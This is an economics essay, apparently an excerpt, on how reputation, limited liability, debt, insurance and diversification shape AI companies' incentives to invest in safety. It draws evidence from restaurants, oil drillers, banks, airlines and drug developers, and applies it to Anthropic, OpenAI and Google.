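A firm that sells several products under one name has more to lose if one of them fails. In *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (1988), Wernerfelt showed that a firm risks an established product's sales when it gives a new product the same name. Customers who understand this have reason to trust the new product, since a firm that knew it was bad would do better to sell it under a new name. In *Stretching Firm and Brand Reputation* (2000), Cabral assumed that firms differ in underlying quality and that customers judge a firm by everything that carries its name. In his model, among firms with equally good records, the ones that extend their name to a new product are those that know, as customers do not, that their quality is high.

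A firm can therefore partly choose f. Google gave Bard its own name and described it as an experiment, which partly separated the chatbot from the search engine. It has since added Gemini, under that name, to search, email and phones, so a Gemini failure would now be harder to separate from the rest of Google.

Restaurants provide good evidence that a shared name makes firms more careful. Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, studied 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between 1995 and 1998. Inspectors scored each kitchen out of 100, deducting points for problems such as signs of cockroaches or food at the wrong temperature. Until January 1998, customers hardly ever saw the scores and inspectors could not issue fines, so restaurants that kept their kitchens clean must have had other reasons. One reason for a chain was that a customer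 who fell ill at one branch might avoid all of them.

| Average hygiene score | Before customers saw grades | After |
|---|---|---|
| All restaurants | 76.8 | 89.6 |
| Chain restaurants run by the company | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Chain restaurants run by franchisees | 81.8 | 92.9 |

Jin and Leslie found that, before the grades appeared, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than independent ones, after allowing for location, cuisine, size and other differences. Chains with more branches in Los Angeles scored higher still.

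Jin and Leslie used a policy change to test whether chains had cleaner kitchens because of their reputations or because cleaning cost them less. After a television exposé, the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Customers who can read the grade no longer need to rely on a chain's name, so any advantage that came from reputation should shrink, while one that came from lower costs should mostly survive. Chains improved by 3.9 points less than independent restaurants, which suggests that reputation explained much of their lead.

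Franchisees provide another test, because a franchisee keeps the profit of one branch and bears little of the harm that a dirty kitchen does to the rest of the chain. At Burger King, franchised branches scored 4.9 points below company-run branches before the grades were introduced and about the same afterwards. But across all chains the gap was only about 0.6 points once Jin and Leslie allowed for other differences, and at McDonald's the franchisees did slightly better.

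Reputation alone was far from enough. About three quarters of the restaurants fell short of an A before the grades appeared, and even the branches that chains ran themselves gained almost ten points once customers could see how clean they were.

The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because Alphabet's products are much less alike than two branches of Burger King. The branches sell the same food from similar kitchens, so a customer who gets a bad meal at one has reason to doubt the other. A dangerous answer from Gemini would give users good reason to distrust Gemini in Gmail, but almost no reason to distrust YouTube's videos or Google's maps. I expect f to be large for products that contain the same model and small for the rest.

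Diners also learn from experience, because mild food poisoning is common. Nobody can learn that way about a kind of accident that has never happened, so reputation should do more to prevent everyday errors than to prevent a first catastrophe. The head of an AI division in a large company may also behave a little like a franchisee, if the company rewards the division's own sales but spreads the damage from an accident across the rest of the company.

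Alphabet lost less than a tenth of its value after the faulty Bard advertisement, which is a rough guide to how much such a failure can hurt a parent company. But investors may have been reacting mainly to the chance that Google would lose searches to Microsoft, in which case the fall is weak evidence of how an accident would affect Google's reputation. Withdrawals of dangerous drugs are a better test of reputational damage, because the maker's other drugs are different products.

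### Damages the firm cannot pay

Courts can make a firm pay for harm to other people, but only up to what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that when the harm could exceed that limit, the firm ignores the part it could never pay and so takes too little care. It also takes on too many dangerous activities and has little reason to insure fully, since much of the cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A firm close to bankruptcy may even seek out gambles, a behavior economists call risk-shifting.

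In the earlier example, suppose a court would award damages of $1,000 billion and f is zero, so reputation plays no part. An accident would already destroy everything the lab has, so the lab still spends $3.0 billion. The diversified company would lose its $200 billion AI business and have to pay the damages out of its other businesses. With $1,200 billion at stake, it spends $4.8 billion, which leaves it with about a sixth of the lab's risk.

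That advantage disappears if the AI business is a separate subsidiary and the courts will not make the parent pay. The company then has only $200 billion at stake and spends $3.0 billion, like the lab. Shareholders, including parent companies, are not normally liable for a company's debts, but courts make exceptions, and a parent can be liable for its own actions. A company that builds a model into its own search engine would struggle to argue that it was not responsible for the model.

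Damages from an accident can exceed a diversified company's value too. If they reached $10 trillion, a company worth $2.2 trillion could lose at most that value, and it would spend $5.4 billion on safety. Counting everyone's losses would justify spending $6.9 billion.

The liability rule also affects how much care a firm takes. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that a negligence rule can lead a firm with limited assets to take more care, because meeting the standard removes its liability. Suppose an accident would directly cost the lab half its value and damages would take the other half. Under strict liability the lab would spend $3.0 billion on safety. Under negligence it would spend up to about $3.8 billion to meet the standard and avoid damages, but it would ignore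 a standard of $4.8 billion as too expensive.

### What happened when Texas made drillers insure themselves

Oil and gas companies in Texas used to be able to pollute groundwater or abandon a well, then avoid the costs by going bankrupt. A 2001 law required them to obtain a bond, a form of insurance, to cover environmental costs that they might not be able to pay. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure how much bankruptcy protection had affected the companies' behaviour. The rule took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence in the year from March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when.

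Many small companies closed. In the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the share of companies leaving the industry that year by five to seven percentage points, from about 10%. Twenty-eight percent of the smallest fifth of companies left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth.

The companies that left also cleaned up more. Small companies going out of business had been leaving about 0.09 abandoned wells per lease they operated, and this fell to about 0.03. Large companies showed no clear change. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 22% to 24% across the state. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by about 69% per active rig, or by 51% compared with Louisiana, which had no such rule. The blowout records cover the whole state, so they cannot show which companies improved.

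The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes how insurers set premiums according to a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for damage. Violations by small drillers fell noticeably, while those by large drillers barely changed. Production shifted towards larger companies with better records. The large companies had apparently already been behaving as if they would have to pay for their accidents.

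This supports Shavell's theory, but it is evidence about size rather than diversification. A large Texan producer might own nothing but oil and gas wells, but it had many of them, and most would survive an accident at one, leaving the firm able to pay for the damage. Anthropic is worth far more than any of these companies, and more than most diversified ones, but nearly all of its value lies in one family of models. An accident that ruined confidence in Claude would destroy the assets Anthropic needed to compensate the victims.

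Large companies can also pass their risks to smaller ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of well transfers in four states between 1992 and 2023. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (2026), they found that wells producing little oil or gas often went from valuable companies to smaller ones with little capital. Transferred wells were five percentage points less likely to be plugged, which typically costs between $22,000 and $180,000 per well. Some buyers may have had lower running costs, so the sales were not necessarily made to avoid the clean-up.

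A diversified technology company could do something similar by holding shares in a lab instead of building the riskiest models itself. Google and Amazon, as shareholders in Anthropic, would normally lose no more than their stakes if the lab owed huge damages. There is no evidence that they invested for this reason, and both also build their own models.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Victims have a reason to sue whichever company can pay. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, sued both the start-up and Google in October 2024. Google had licensed the start-up's technology but did not run the chatbot. A federal judge let the claims against Google proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle this case and several others. A partnership with a small company may therefore give a large one less protection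 from lawsuits than it expects.

OpenAI has also faced similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued it for wrongful death in August 2025. The *New York Times* sued both OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for training models on its articles. Meta won a ruling in June 2025 against authors who objected to its training models on their books, though the judge thought such training would often be illegal and that these authors had argued their case badly.

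The largest settlement so far, Anthropic's with authors, was also over copyright, and the legal blog Policyholder Pulse puts it at $1.5 billion. That is only a tenth of one percent of the company's value when it went public. In the earlier example, adding $1.5 billion to the lab's loss from an accident would raise its safety spending by about $7 million. Lawsuits on this scale give a firm good reason to fix the particular fault that led to them, but they hardly change how much it has at stake in a catastrophe.

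The Texas rule relied on insurers willing to cover drillers and charge the risky ones more, but insurers are now moving away from AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and the exclusions began to take effect as early as January 2026. By April, regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to reporting by *The Information* cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that insurers had won approvals in all 50 states by July. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes sweeping exclusions in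 cyber and professional liability policies as well.

Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI. The Stack's *You’ve put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong* reports that insurers are even warier of the developers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. AI Central's *The coverage gap* explains that insurers cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. The loss that Kalinich considered manageable is only a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Some insurers have nevertheless begun to sell policies written specifically for AI.

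Going without insurance can make a firm more careful, because it pays in full for any loss it can afford. But then no insurer inspects the firm's work or charges it more for taking risks. If a government copied the Texas rule and required AI developers to guarantee payment of $1 trillion, a lab could not buy that much cover. A diversified company might pledge its other businesses instead. Such a rule would probably favour diversified companies and could drive out labs whatever their safety record.

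### Who pays when a customer's AI goes wrong

Developers can also leave the cost of accidents with their customers. The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that both single-product labs (OpenAI and Anthropic) and diversified companies (Google and Microsoft) limit their liability to twelve months of fees and exclude indirect losses. A hospital that pays $1 million a year for a model could recover at most $1 million under such a contract, however much a failure cost it.

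*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one supplier sells an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before they compete for travellers. If the model gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the fine or the loss of reputation, and the supplier loses nothing directly.

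The supplier still has some reason to make the model safer, because agencies will pay more for a safer one. But it bears the whole cost of the training and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost the supplier $60 million and save the agencies $100 million. If bargaining would give the supplier half of the saving, it would earn only $50 million, so it decides against the training, although the industry would have gained $40 million overall. The agencies would be willing to cover the cost between them, but they negotiate separately, after the supplier has decided.

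The supplier may collect far less safety data than would be best for the industry. When agencies pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the supplier collects a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the ideal amount. Here φ is the supplier's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its general safety data carries over to the agencies' tasks. If both are one half, the supplier collects a quarter of the ideal amount.

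Tsoy concludes only that the supplier may underinvest, because competition among agencies pushes toward more investment. Each agency wants lower accident costs than its rivals, so agencies tend to value safety more than would be best for the industry's combined profits. They also make up for part of the supplier's shortfall, so it is likely to matter most for work that customers cannot do themselves, such as changing how the developer trains the underlying model.

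In Tsoy's model, a supplier also invests more in safety when customers pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each use. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so under this model its incentive to invest in safety is weaker. In an extension that Tsoy sketches, competition from rival suppliers would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged.

Moving existing liability from the agencies to the supplier would not make the model safer either, because the supplier would raise its fees to match. By that reasoning, the liability caps in AI contracts matter less than they seem to, at least for losses that customers already bear and understand. New liability for harm that nobody currently pays for can raise safety investment. But it also reduces investment by making the whole business less profitable, so it works best when spending on safety can prevent the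 harm.

A company that runs the model in its own products is both the supplier and the travel agency. Tsoy does not model this case, but such a company seems likely to recover more of the benefit of safety, because it does not have to bargain for a share. Suppose accidents would cost the businesses using a model $100 billion. Under the earlier formula, a supplier that recovers half of any saving through its fees would spend $1.6 billion on safety, while a company that owned all those businesses would spend $2.3 billion.

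This inference favours companies that use their own models, whether or not they are diversified. It applies to Google when it puts Gemini into search and to Meta when it uses a model to choose advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic, though pure-play labs, would also lose revenue directly if customers left ChatGPT or Claude Code. But when Google sells Gemini to other businesses through its cloud, it has the same problem as any other supplier.

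It also applies only to accidents that hurt the product's owner. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Running its own products gives a company no extra reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers.

Regulation could widen the difference in safety incentives between selling a model and using it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak safety standard imposed only on a supplier's customers can make the final product less safe, because the supplier does less safety work and relies on its customers to meet the standard. Tsoy's model, which handles costs and bargaining differently, does not produce this result. If the effect is real, it should be weaker where a company uses its own model, because the company would have to do the remaining safety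 work itself.

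## Whether dependence on one product makes a firm careful or reckless

Whether the fear of an accident makes a single-product lab careful depends on how much its owners still have to lose. If the lab is likely to fail anyway, a risky shortcut may be the owners' best chance of saving it.

### One brand as collateral

Klein and Leffler argued that a brand is collateral that customers can destroy by leaving. If so, a single-product lab has nearly its whole value at stake.

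An ordinary product recall costs a company far less than that. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013, preliminary draft) covers 816 American recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods between 2006 and 2010. Over the eleven trading days around the announcement, the company's shares lost an average of 1.72%, or about $286 million, after adjusting for market movements. Large manufacturers usually sell many products, and few recalls threaten all of them.

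Other results in the draft weaken the argument that dependence on one product makes a firm careful. Companies that had invested more in their brands suffered less, so a good reputation can also limit a firm's losses. Rivals' shares tended to fall slightly too, perhaps because investors expected stricter rules for the whole industry. If an accident at one AI lab would hurt the others, the lab that caused it would bear only part of the industry's loss.

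Business customers, whom CNAS expects to be more cautious than consumers, may pay extra for a reliable model. If they are free to leave, a lab could lose revenue within weeks of a serious lapse. But Anthropic is trying to make leaving harder. Kahn reports that it offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they cannot cancel. Such contracts make its revenue steadier, but they also weaken the customers' threat to leave.

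### Why valuable licences made banks cautious

For decades, American banks had an unusually good opportunity to gamble because the government insured their deposits and charged every bank the same rate, however risky its loans. Depositors had no reason to avoid a reckless bank, and if its gambles failed, the insurer covered much of the loss. Yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s.

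Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that banks had been cautious because their licences were valuable. Regulation had limited competition, so a bank could expect years of good profits from its licence, and it would lose the licence if it failed.

A hypothetical bank has $5 million of its owners' money and a licence worth $20 million. If the owners lend safely, they keep $25 million. They could instead make risky loans that have an even chance of earning another $15 million or ruining the bank. That would leave them with either $40 million or nothing, an average of $20 million, so they lend safely. But if competition cuts the licence's value to $5 million, the owners have less to lose. Safe lending then leaves them with $10 million, while the same risky loans leave them with an average of $12.5 million.

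Keeley found this pattern in large American banks. Those with more market power, which he measured by comparing the market value of their assets with the value recorded in their accounts, held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. As competition reduced the value of licences, banks took on riskier assets and held less capital. Most later studies, though not all, have supported the link between valuable licences and caution.

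An AI lab's equivalent of the licence is the profit it expects from future models. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut its prices, and CNAS says it is unclear how much of the market will go to "good enough" models that customers treat as interchangeable. If cheap models eliminated most of the profit, labs would have less reason to protect their business. More competition could therefore make a single-product lab less careful, even if its technology and staff stayed the same.

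A government rescue could have a similar effect to deposit insurance. CNAS warns that an AI provider might become too big to fail. If investors and suppliers expected the government to save it, they would have less reason to worry about the risks the provider took.

### Gambling when the creditors bear the losses

Even without government insurance, owners can also gamble at other people's expense, because limited liability means they don't have to repay debts that their company cannot pay. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, explained that the owners of a heavily indebted company may prefer a risky plan even when it lowers the company's total value, because they keep the gains while creditors bear much of the loss, a problem known as risk-shifting. A fixed commitment to buy computing power works much like a debt, because the lab owes the money whether or not it has customers.

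Suppose a lab owes 100 in fixed commitments. A careful plan with full testing would make the lab worth 90 for certain. A fast plan would make it worth 200 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, because the rushed model would fail or cause an accident. The careful plan has the higher expected value, 90 compared with 80, but the creditors would take all 90, leaving the owners nothing. The fast plan gives the owners a 40% chance of keeping 100 after paying the creditors, which is worth 40 on average, so they choose the fast plan.

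Now suppose the lab belongs to a parent company that has 500 of other assets and guarantees the commitments. If the lab is careful, the parent has to add 10 to pay the creditors in full and ends up with 490. If the lab is fast, the parent has a 40% chance of ending up with 600 and a 60% chance of ending up with 400, or 480 on average, so it prefers the lab to be careful.

| Who owns the lab | Owners get from care | Owners get from speed | Choice |
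|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with no other assets at risk | 0 | 40 | Speed |
| Parent with 500 that guarantees the commitments | 490 | 480 | Care |
| Parent with 500 and no guarantee | 500 | 540 | Speed |

The parent's wealth makes the lab careful only because of the guarantee. Without one, the parent can let the lab go bankrupt and keep its 500, just as it could avoid paying damages through a separate subsidiary. The parent prefers care only if it guarantees more than 83 of the 100. Reputation could replace a guarantee if the fast plan's failure would also destroy more than about 13% of the parent's other businesses.

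Even with a full guarantee, the parent accepts any gamble that is profitable on average. If the fast plan's chance of success rose to 50%, the parent would get 500 from it on average and would choose it too, even if failure would greatly harm the public. So a guarantee stops the parent from gambling at its creditors' expense, but it doesn't protect anyone else an accident might hurt.

A lab without a parent can also choose care if it is far enough from failure. With this fast plan, its owners prefer care when:

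value of the lab under the careful plan > 80 + 0.6 × fixed commitments

The 80 is the average value of the fast plan, and 0.6 is the chance that it fails and leaves the creditors unpaid. With commitments of 100, the careful plan must be worth more than 140, so that the owners keep more than 40 after paying what they owe. With no commitments, the original careful plan would be enough, because its value of 90 exceeds 80. A firm's commitments can therefore determine whether the same people, with the same technology, act carefully or recklessly.

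Creditors can foresee this, and Jensen and Meckling expected them to charge more or to restrict what a company may do. But restrictions can make a company less safe. Many loans carry covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt, and lenders can intervene when a company breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that such interventions lead to more injuries among ordinary employees, because lenders press the company to cut costs. Lenders dislike gambles that could bankrupt the borrower, but they may gain little from safety spending whose benefits come after the loan is repaid.

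### Safety at firms short of money

A firm under financial strain may cut safety spending without deliberately gambling. Maintenance and training are tempting to postpone because they cost money now, while the accidents they prevent may be years away.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating profit margins in the previous year. She controlled for differences in experience, flight length, foreign routes and flying conditions in Alaska. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

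Rose compared each airline with itself over time and found that it tended to have more accidents after its less profitable years. The estimated effect became larger and more precise in this comparison. This pattern is hard to explain by well-run airlines being both more profitable and safer.

The effect was strongest among small airlines, where the same rise in margin implied roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines. She suggested that they might find it easier to raise money, or that government inspectors might give them less freedom to cut corners. The accident data were too sparse to prove that small and large airlines differed, but reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986 showed a clear difference.

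Later research conflicts with the simple idea that the weakest firms are the most dangerous. Madsen studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were well above or well below their targets, according to BYU, his university. Each 10% deviation from the target went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers who can still just reach a target may be the most tempted to save money on safety, while those who have clearly missed it have less to gain. Similarly, a 2017 study by Caskey and Ozel found that workplace injuries were more common at companies that had met or only just beaten analysts' profit forecasts, which Anthropic now faces every quarter.

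In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) examined many more industries. They matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

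Debt might still have risen for reasons that also affected safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash for unrelated reasons. A tax holiday in 2004 let some companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies that happened to have large debts falling due. Changes in the oil price raised or lowered the amount oil producers could spend on their other businesses. The results broadly agreed, especially for companies with more debt, and implied that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%.

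The oil price test is the most relevant to diversified companies. Cohn and Wardlaw excluded the oil fields and looked at the same companies' other workplaces. Their results suggest that oil profits helped to pay for safety in unrelated businesses, much as advertising profits could pay for safety research at Google DeepMind. A shortage of money in one business would also affect the others, so a fall in advertising profits could reduce spending on AI safety. The test covered only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies, so it is suggestive at best.

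Unsafe products are a closer parallel to the problem of AI than workplace injuries are. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more severe product recalls. They also studied events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, and found more recalls among companies that had more debt due when the financial crisis began. In their 2013 draft, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of debt raised the chance of a recall in a given year by 1.28 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6.73%.

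In the draft, large companies were much more likely to have a recall, partly because they sell more products that might go wrong. Companies that made more of their own inputs had fewer recalls, which fits the earlier argument about companies that use their own models.

Together, these studies make it fairly likely that financial strain reduces ordinary safety spending, though the effects are modest. They provide less evidence about racing, because none of them measured whether a firm launched a product too early. There is also some evidence that debt improves safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer workplace safety violations, but they note that its sample was small and that a company could cut spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. An AI lab short of money might similarly keep publishing legally required test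 results while cutting research whose absence outsiders wouldn't notice.

### When the parent has plenty of money

A diversified company's wealth helps only if head office spends some of it on safety. Managers there usually know less about a division's risks than the people who work in it, and they often judge the division by its costs and sales. Those figures include the expense of a safety team but not the accidents it prevents.

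Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP could easily have afforded the valve, but a refinery with a tight budget can skimp on safety as a poor company would, even when its parent is rich. An AI division with a fixed budget and a launch date could do the same.

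Head offices can also be too generous to weak divisions. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, modelled a company with one strong division and one weak one. The manager of the weak division has less productive work to do, so he loses little by working on his bargaining position instead. The chief executive has to offer him something to stay and work. She personally gives up less by offering a larger investment budget than by offering cash, because the money belongs to the shareholders. The weak division therefore gets too much investment and the strong one too little.

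A diversified company can therefore stay in an AI race that outside investors would have stopped funding. Meta can fund frontier models from its advertising profits even if few customers choose them. The extra money might pay for better testing, but it also keeps another competitor in the market, which pressures the others to hurry. Single-product firms have a similar weakness, since their managers may refuse to drop their only product.

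### Commitments and cash at OpenAI and Anthropic

How close the two main single-product labs are to failure depends partly on their fixed commitments. Anthropic's reported total has grown quickly. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) described the October version of its prospectus, and other reports that month gave different totals depending on what they counted. An amended version in November put all purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

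If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2026, about $67 billion a year, the company would take in about $286 billion by the end of 2030. That is roughly $166 billion less than those obligations, even before it paid its staff. The $93.5 billion share offering would cover a little more than half of that gap. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, and it has told investors that it expects its growth rate to fall.

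Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue from customers still to come, equal to just over 1% of its latest obligations.

Anthropic's current cash position is much better than these totals might suggest. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reported in June that the company had just raised $65 billion privately and expected positive cash flow by 2027 or 2028. Its operations already brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but most of it was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

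Serving customers is also cheap compared with developing new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, a quarter of what it spent on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A lab with those costs could slow its research and easily support itself on revenue from its existing models for a while. But Anthropic has already contracted for much of its future computing, so it would save less by slowing down than one would expect from those figures. It could use some of the spare capacity to serve customers, if it had enough of them.

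OpenAI depends more on investors than Anthropic does, and Futurum Group expected it to keep burning cash for longer. In March 2026 OpenAI announced $122 billion of new funding, enough to cover almost six years of operating losses at the 2025 rate. But it planned to spend much more. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and CNBC reported the following February that the company was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A lab that must soon raise more money has a reason to release an impressive model first, even if it still has plenty of cash.

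Neither lab looks close to bankruptcy. Investors already knew about Anthropic's commitments when they valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its owners have a lot to lose, which should make them careful. But that valuation depends on Anthropic keeping up with its rivals, so the choice between care and speed depends on what the company would be worth if it slowed down.

Suppose rushing out a new model gave Anthropic a 5% chance of ruin and a 95% chance of keeping its $1.5 trillion value. Rushing would cost its owners $75 billion on average, so they should prefer any delay that removes the risk for less than that. By the earlier estimate, a month's delay might lose $560 million in sales, so several months of testing would be far cheaper than rushing. But if customers moved to a rival in the meantime and Anthropic permanently lost a tenth of its value, the delay would cost $150 billion, and its owners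 would do better to rush. A rich lab can therefore act as recklessly as one near failure if it believes that falling behind would ruin it.

Alphabet can pay for a delay out of its advertising profits and does not need to impress new investors before its next model. It is further from failure than either lab, so it has less reason to take a desperate gamble, but Google hurried to launch Bard even without being desperate.

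## Evidence from drug companies

In drug development, outsiders can see how single-product and multi-product companies make the same decision. Companies test each new drug in stages and decide after each stage whether the results justify continuing. Some have only one drug to test, while others have dozens and can drop a disappointing one without losing much.

The tests have three phases. In Phase I, a company gives the drug to a few dozen people to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. In Phase II, the company gives it to as many as a few hundred patients, mainly to see whether it works. Phase III repeats this with up to several thousand patients, and if the results are good, the company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) cites an industry analysis of projects between 2011 and 2020, in which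 the pass rates were 52% for Phase I, 29% for Phase II, 58% for Phase III and 91% for the final review. At those rates, about 8% of projects would pass all four.

At those odds, a company with one drug in Phase I has a 92% chance of ending up with nothing to sell, while a company with twenty would have a 19% chance if each drug succeeded or failed independently.

### Pressing on with the only drug

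Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies put into Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They called a company early-stage if its annual revenue was $30 million or less. Early-stage companies had no drug on the market and usually only one or two in development. The mature companies sold drugs and had many more in testing. Their research budgets averaged $1.7 billion a year, compared with $24 million at the early-stage companies.

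The early-stage companies were much more willing to go on to Phase II, and their drugs then did worse.

| Company testing the drug | Drugs in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 45.3% | 34.9% |
| Early-stage, all | 96 | 61.4% | 13.6% |
| Early-stage, less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 75.6% | 3.2% |

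Better drugs do not seem to explain why early-stage companies continued more often, because their Phase II results were worse. Tumours shrank in 12% of patients in the mature companies' trials and 6% in the early-stage companies' trials. At the early-stage companies with the most cash, the figure was 4%, and only one of their 31 Phase II drugs went on to Phase III.

The tumour results are weaker evidence than the other figures. Among trials that began within two years of Phase I, the gap between mature and early-stage companies was 4.4 percentage points, which could have arisen by chance. It widened to 5.9 points when Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for differences between the drugs and the trials. The difference in approvals was clearer, with mature companies winning approval for 18 of the 63 drugs they moved quickly into Phase II, and early-stage companies for 5 of 59.

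Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the early-stage companies were pursuing more valuable drugs, which would have justified accepting worse odds. Their drugs were about as novel as the mature companies' drugs, judging by how many earlier drugs worked in the same way. The drugs they launched also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year compared with $204 million for the mature companies' drugs, though the early-stage companies launched only seven.

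### What the manager stands to lose

Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern with a simple model of a manager who has just seen the Phase I results. Suppose the drug would be worth $200 million if the Phase II trial succeeds and nothing if it fails. The trial costs $25 million, and the company could sell the drug today for $5 million. Continuing therefore uses up $30 million in trial costs and lost sale proceeds, so the shareholders gain from it only if the chance of success, p, is more than 15%.

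The manager also gets a private benefit from keeping the project alive. If the company's only drug fails, he may lose his job, along with the value of years spent learning about that drug. If this benefit is worth $10 million to him, he continues whenever:

200p − 25 + 10 ≥ 5

This holds for any chance of at least 10%, so a drug with a 12% chance goes into Phase II even though continuing costs the shareholders $6 million on average. A manager who sincerely overrates his drug behaves the same way as one who is protecting his job, so the data do not show which explanation is correct.

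Cash matters because a company without it has to persuade investors to fund its trials. If a drug with a 12% chance of success is worth $24 million on average, investors would refuse to put up $25 million for its trial. A manager with $25 million in the bank could run the trial without asking them.

Senior executives at a mature company choose among many drugs. They may enjoy developing drugs as much as anyone, but they have little reason to prefer a particular one, so they should back the most promising. Guedj and Scharfstein took this idea from Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997), which argues that a head office can create value by moving money from weaker projects to stronger ones, even if it cannot raise more money in total.

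Stein's argument and Scharfstein and Stein's later paper can both be right, even though *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* describes head offices that overfund weak divisions. A chief executive who has to keep the head of a weak division happy faces different pressures from one choosing between two cancer drugs. Stein's model implies that picking winners may work best when head office oversees a small, focused set of projects, presumably because similar projects are easier to compare.

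These results apply only to a limited extent to Alphabet or Meta. The mature companies had many drugs, but most of their business was still drugs. Alphabet's executives have to compare a language model with self-driving cars and advertising, which have much less in common than different drugs do.

Airlines and factories tended to be less safe when money was short, but the single-product drug companies with the most money made the worst decisions about when to stop. These findings are compatible because money pays for maintenance and testing but also frees managers from having to convince outsiders. Anthropic's share offering could have both effects.

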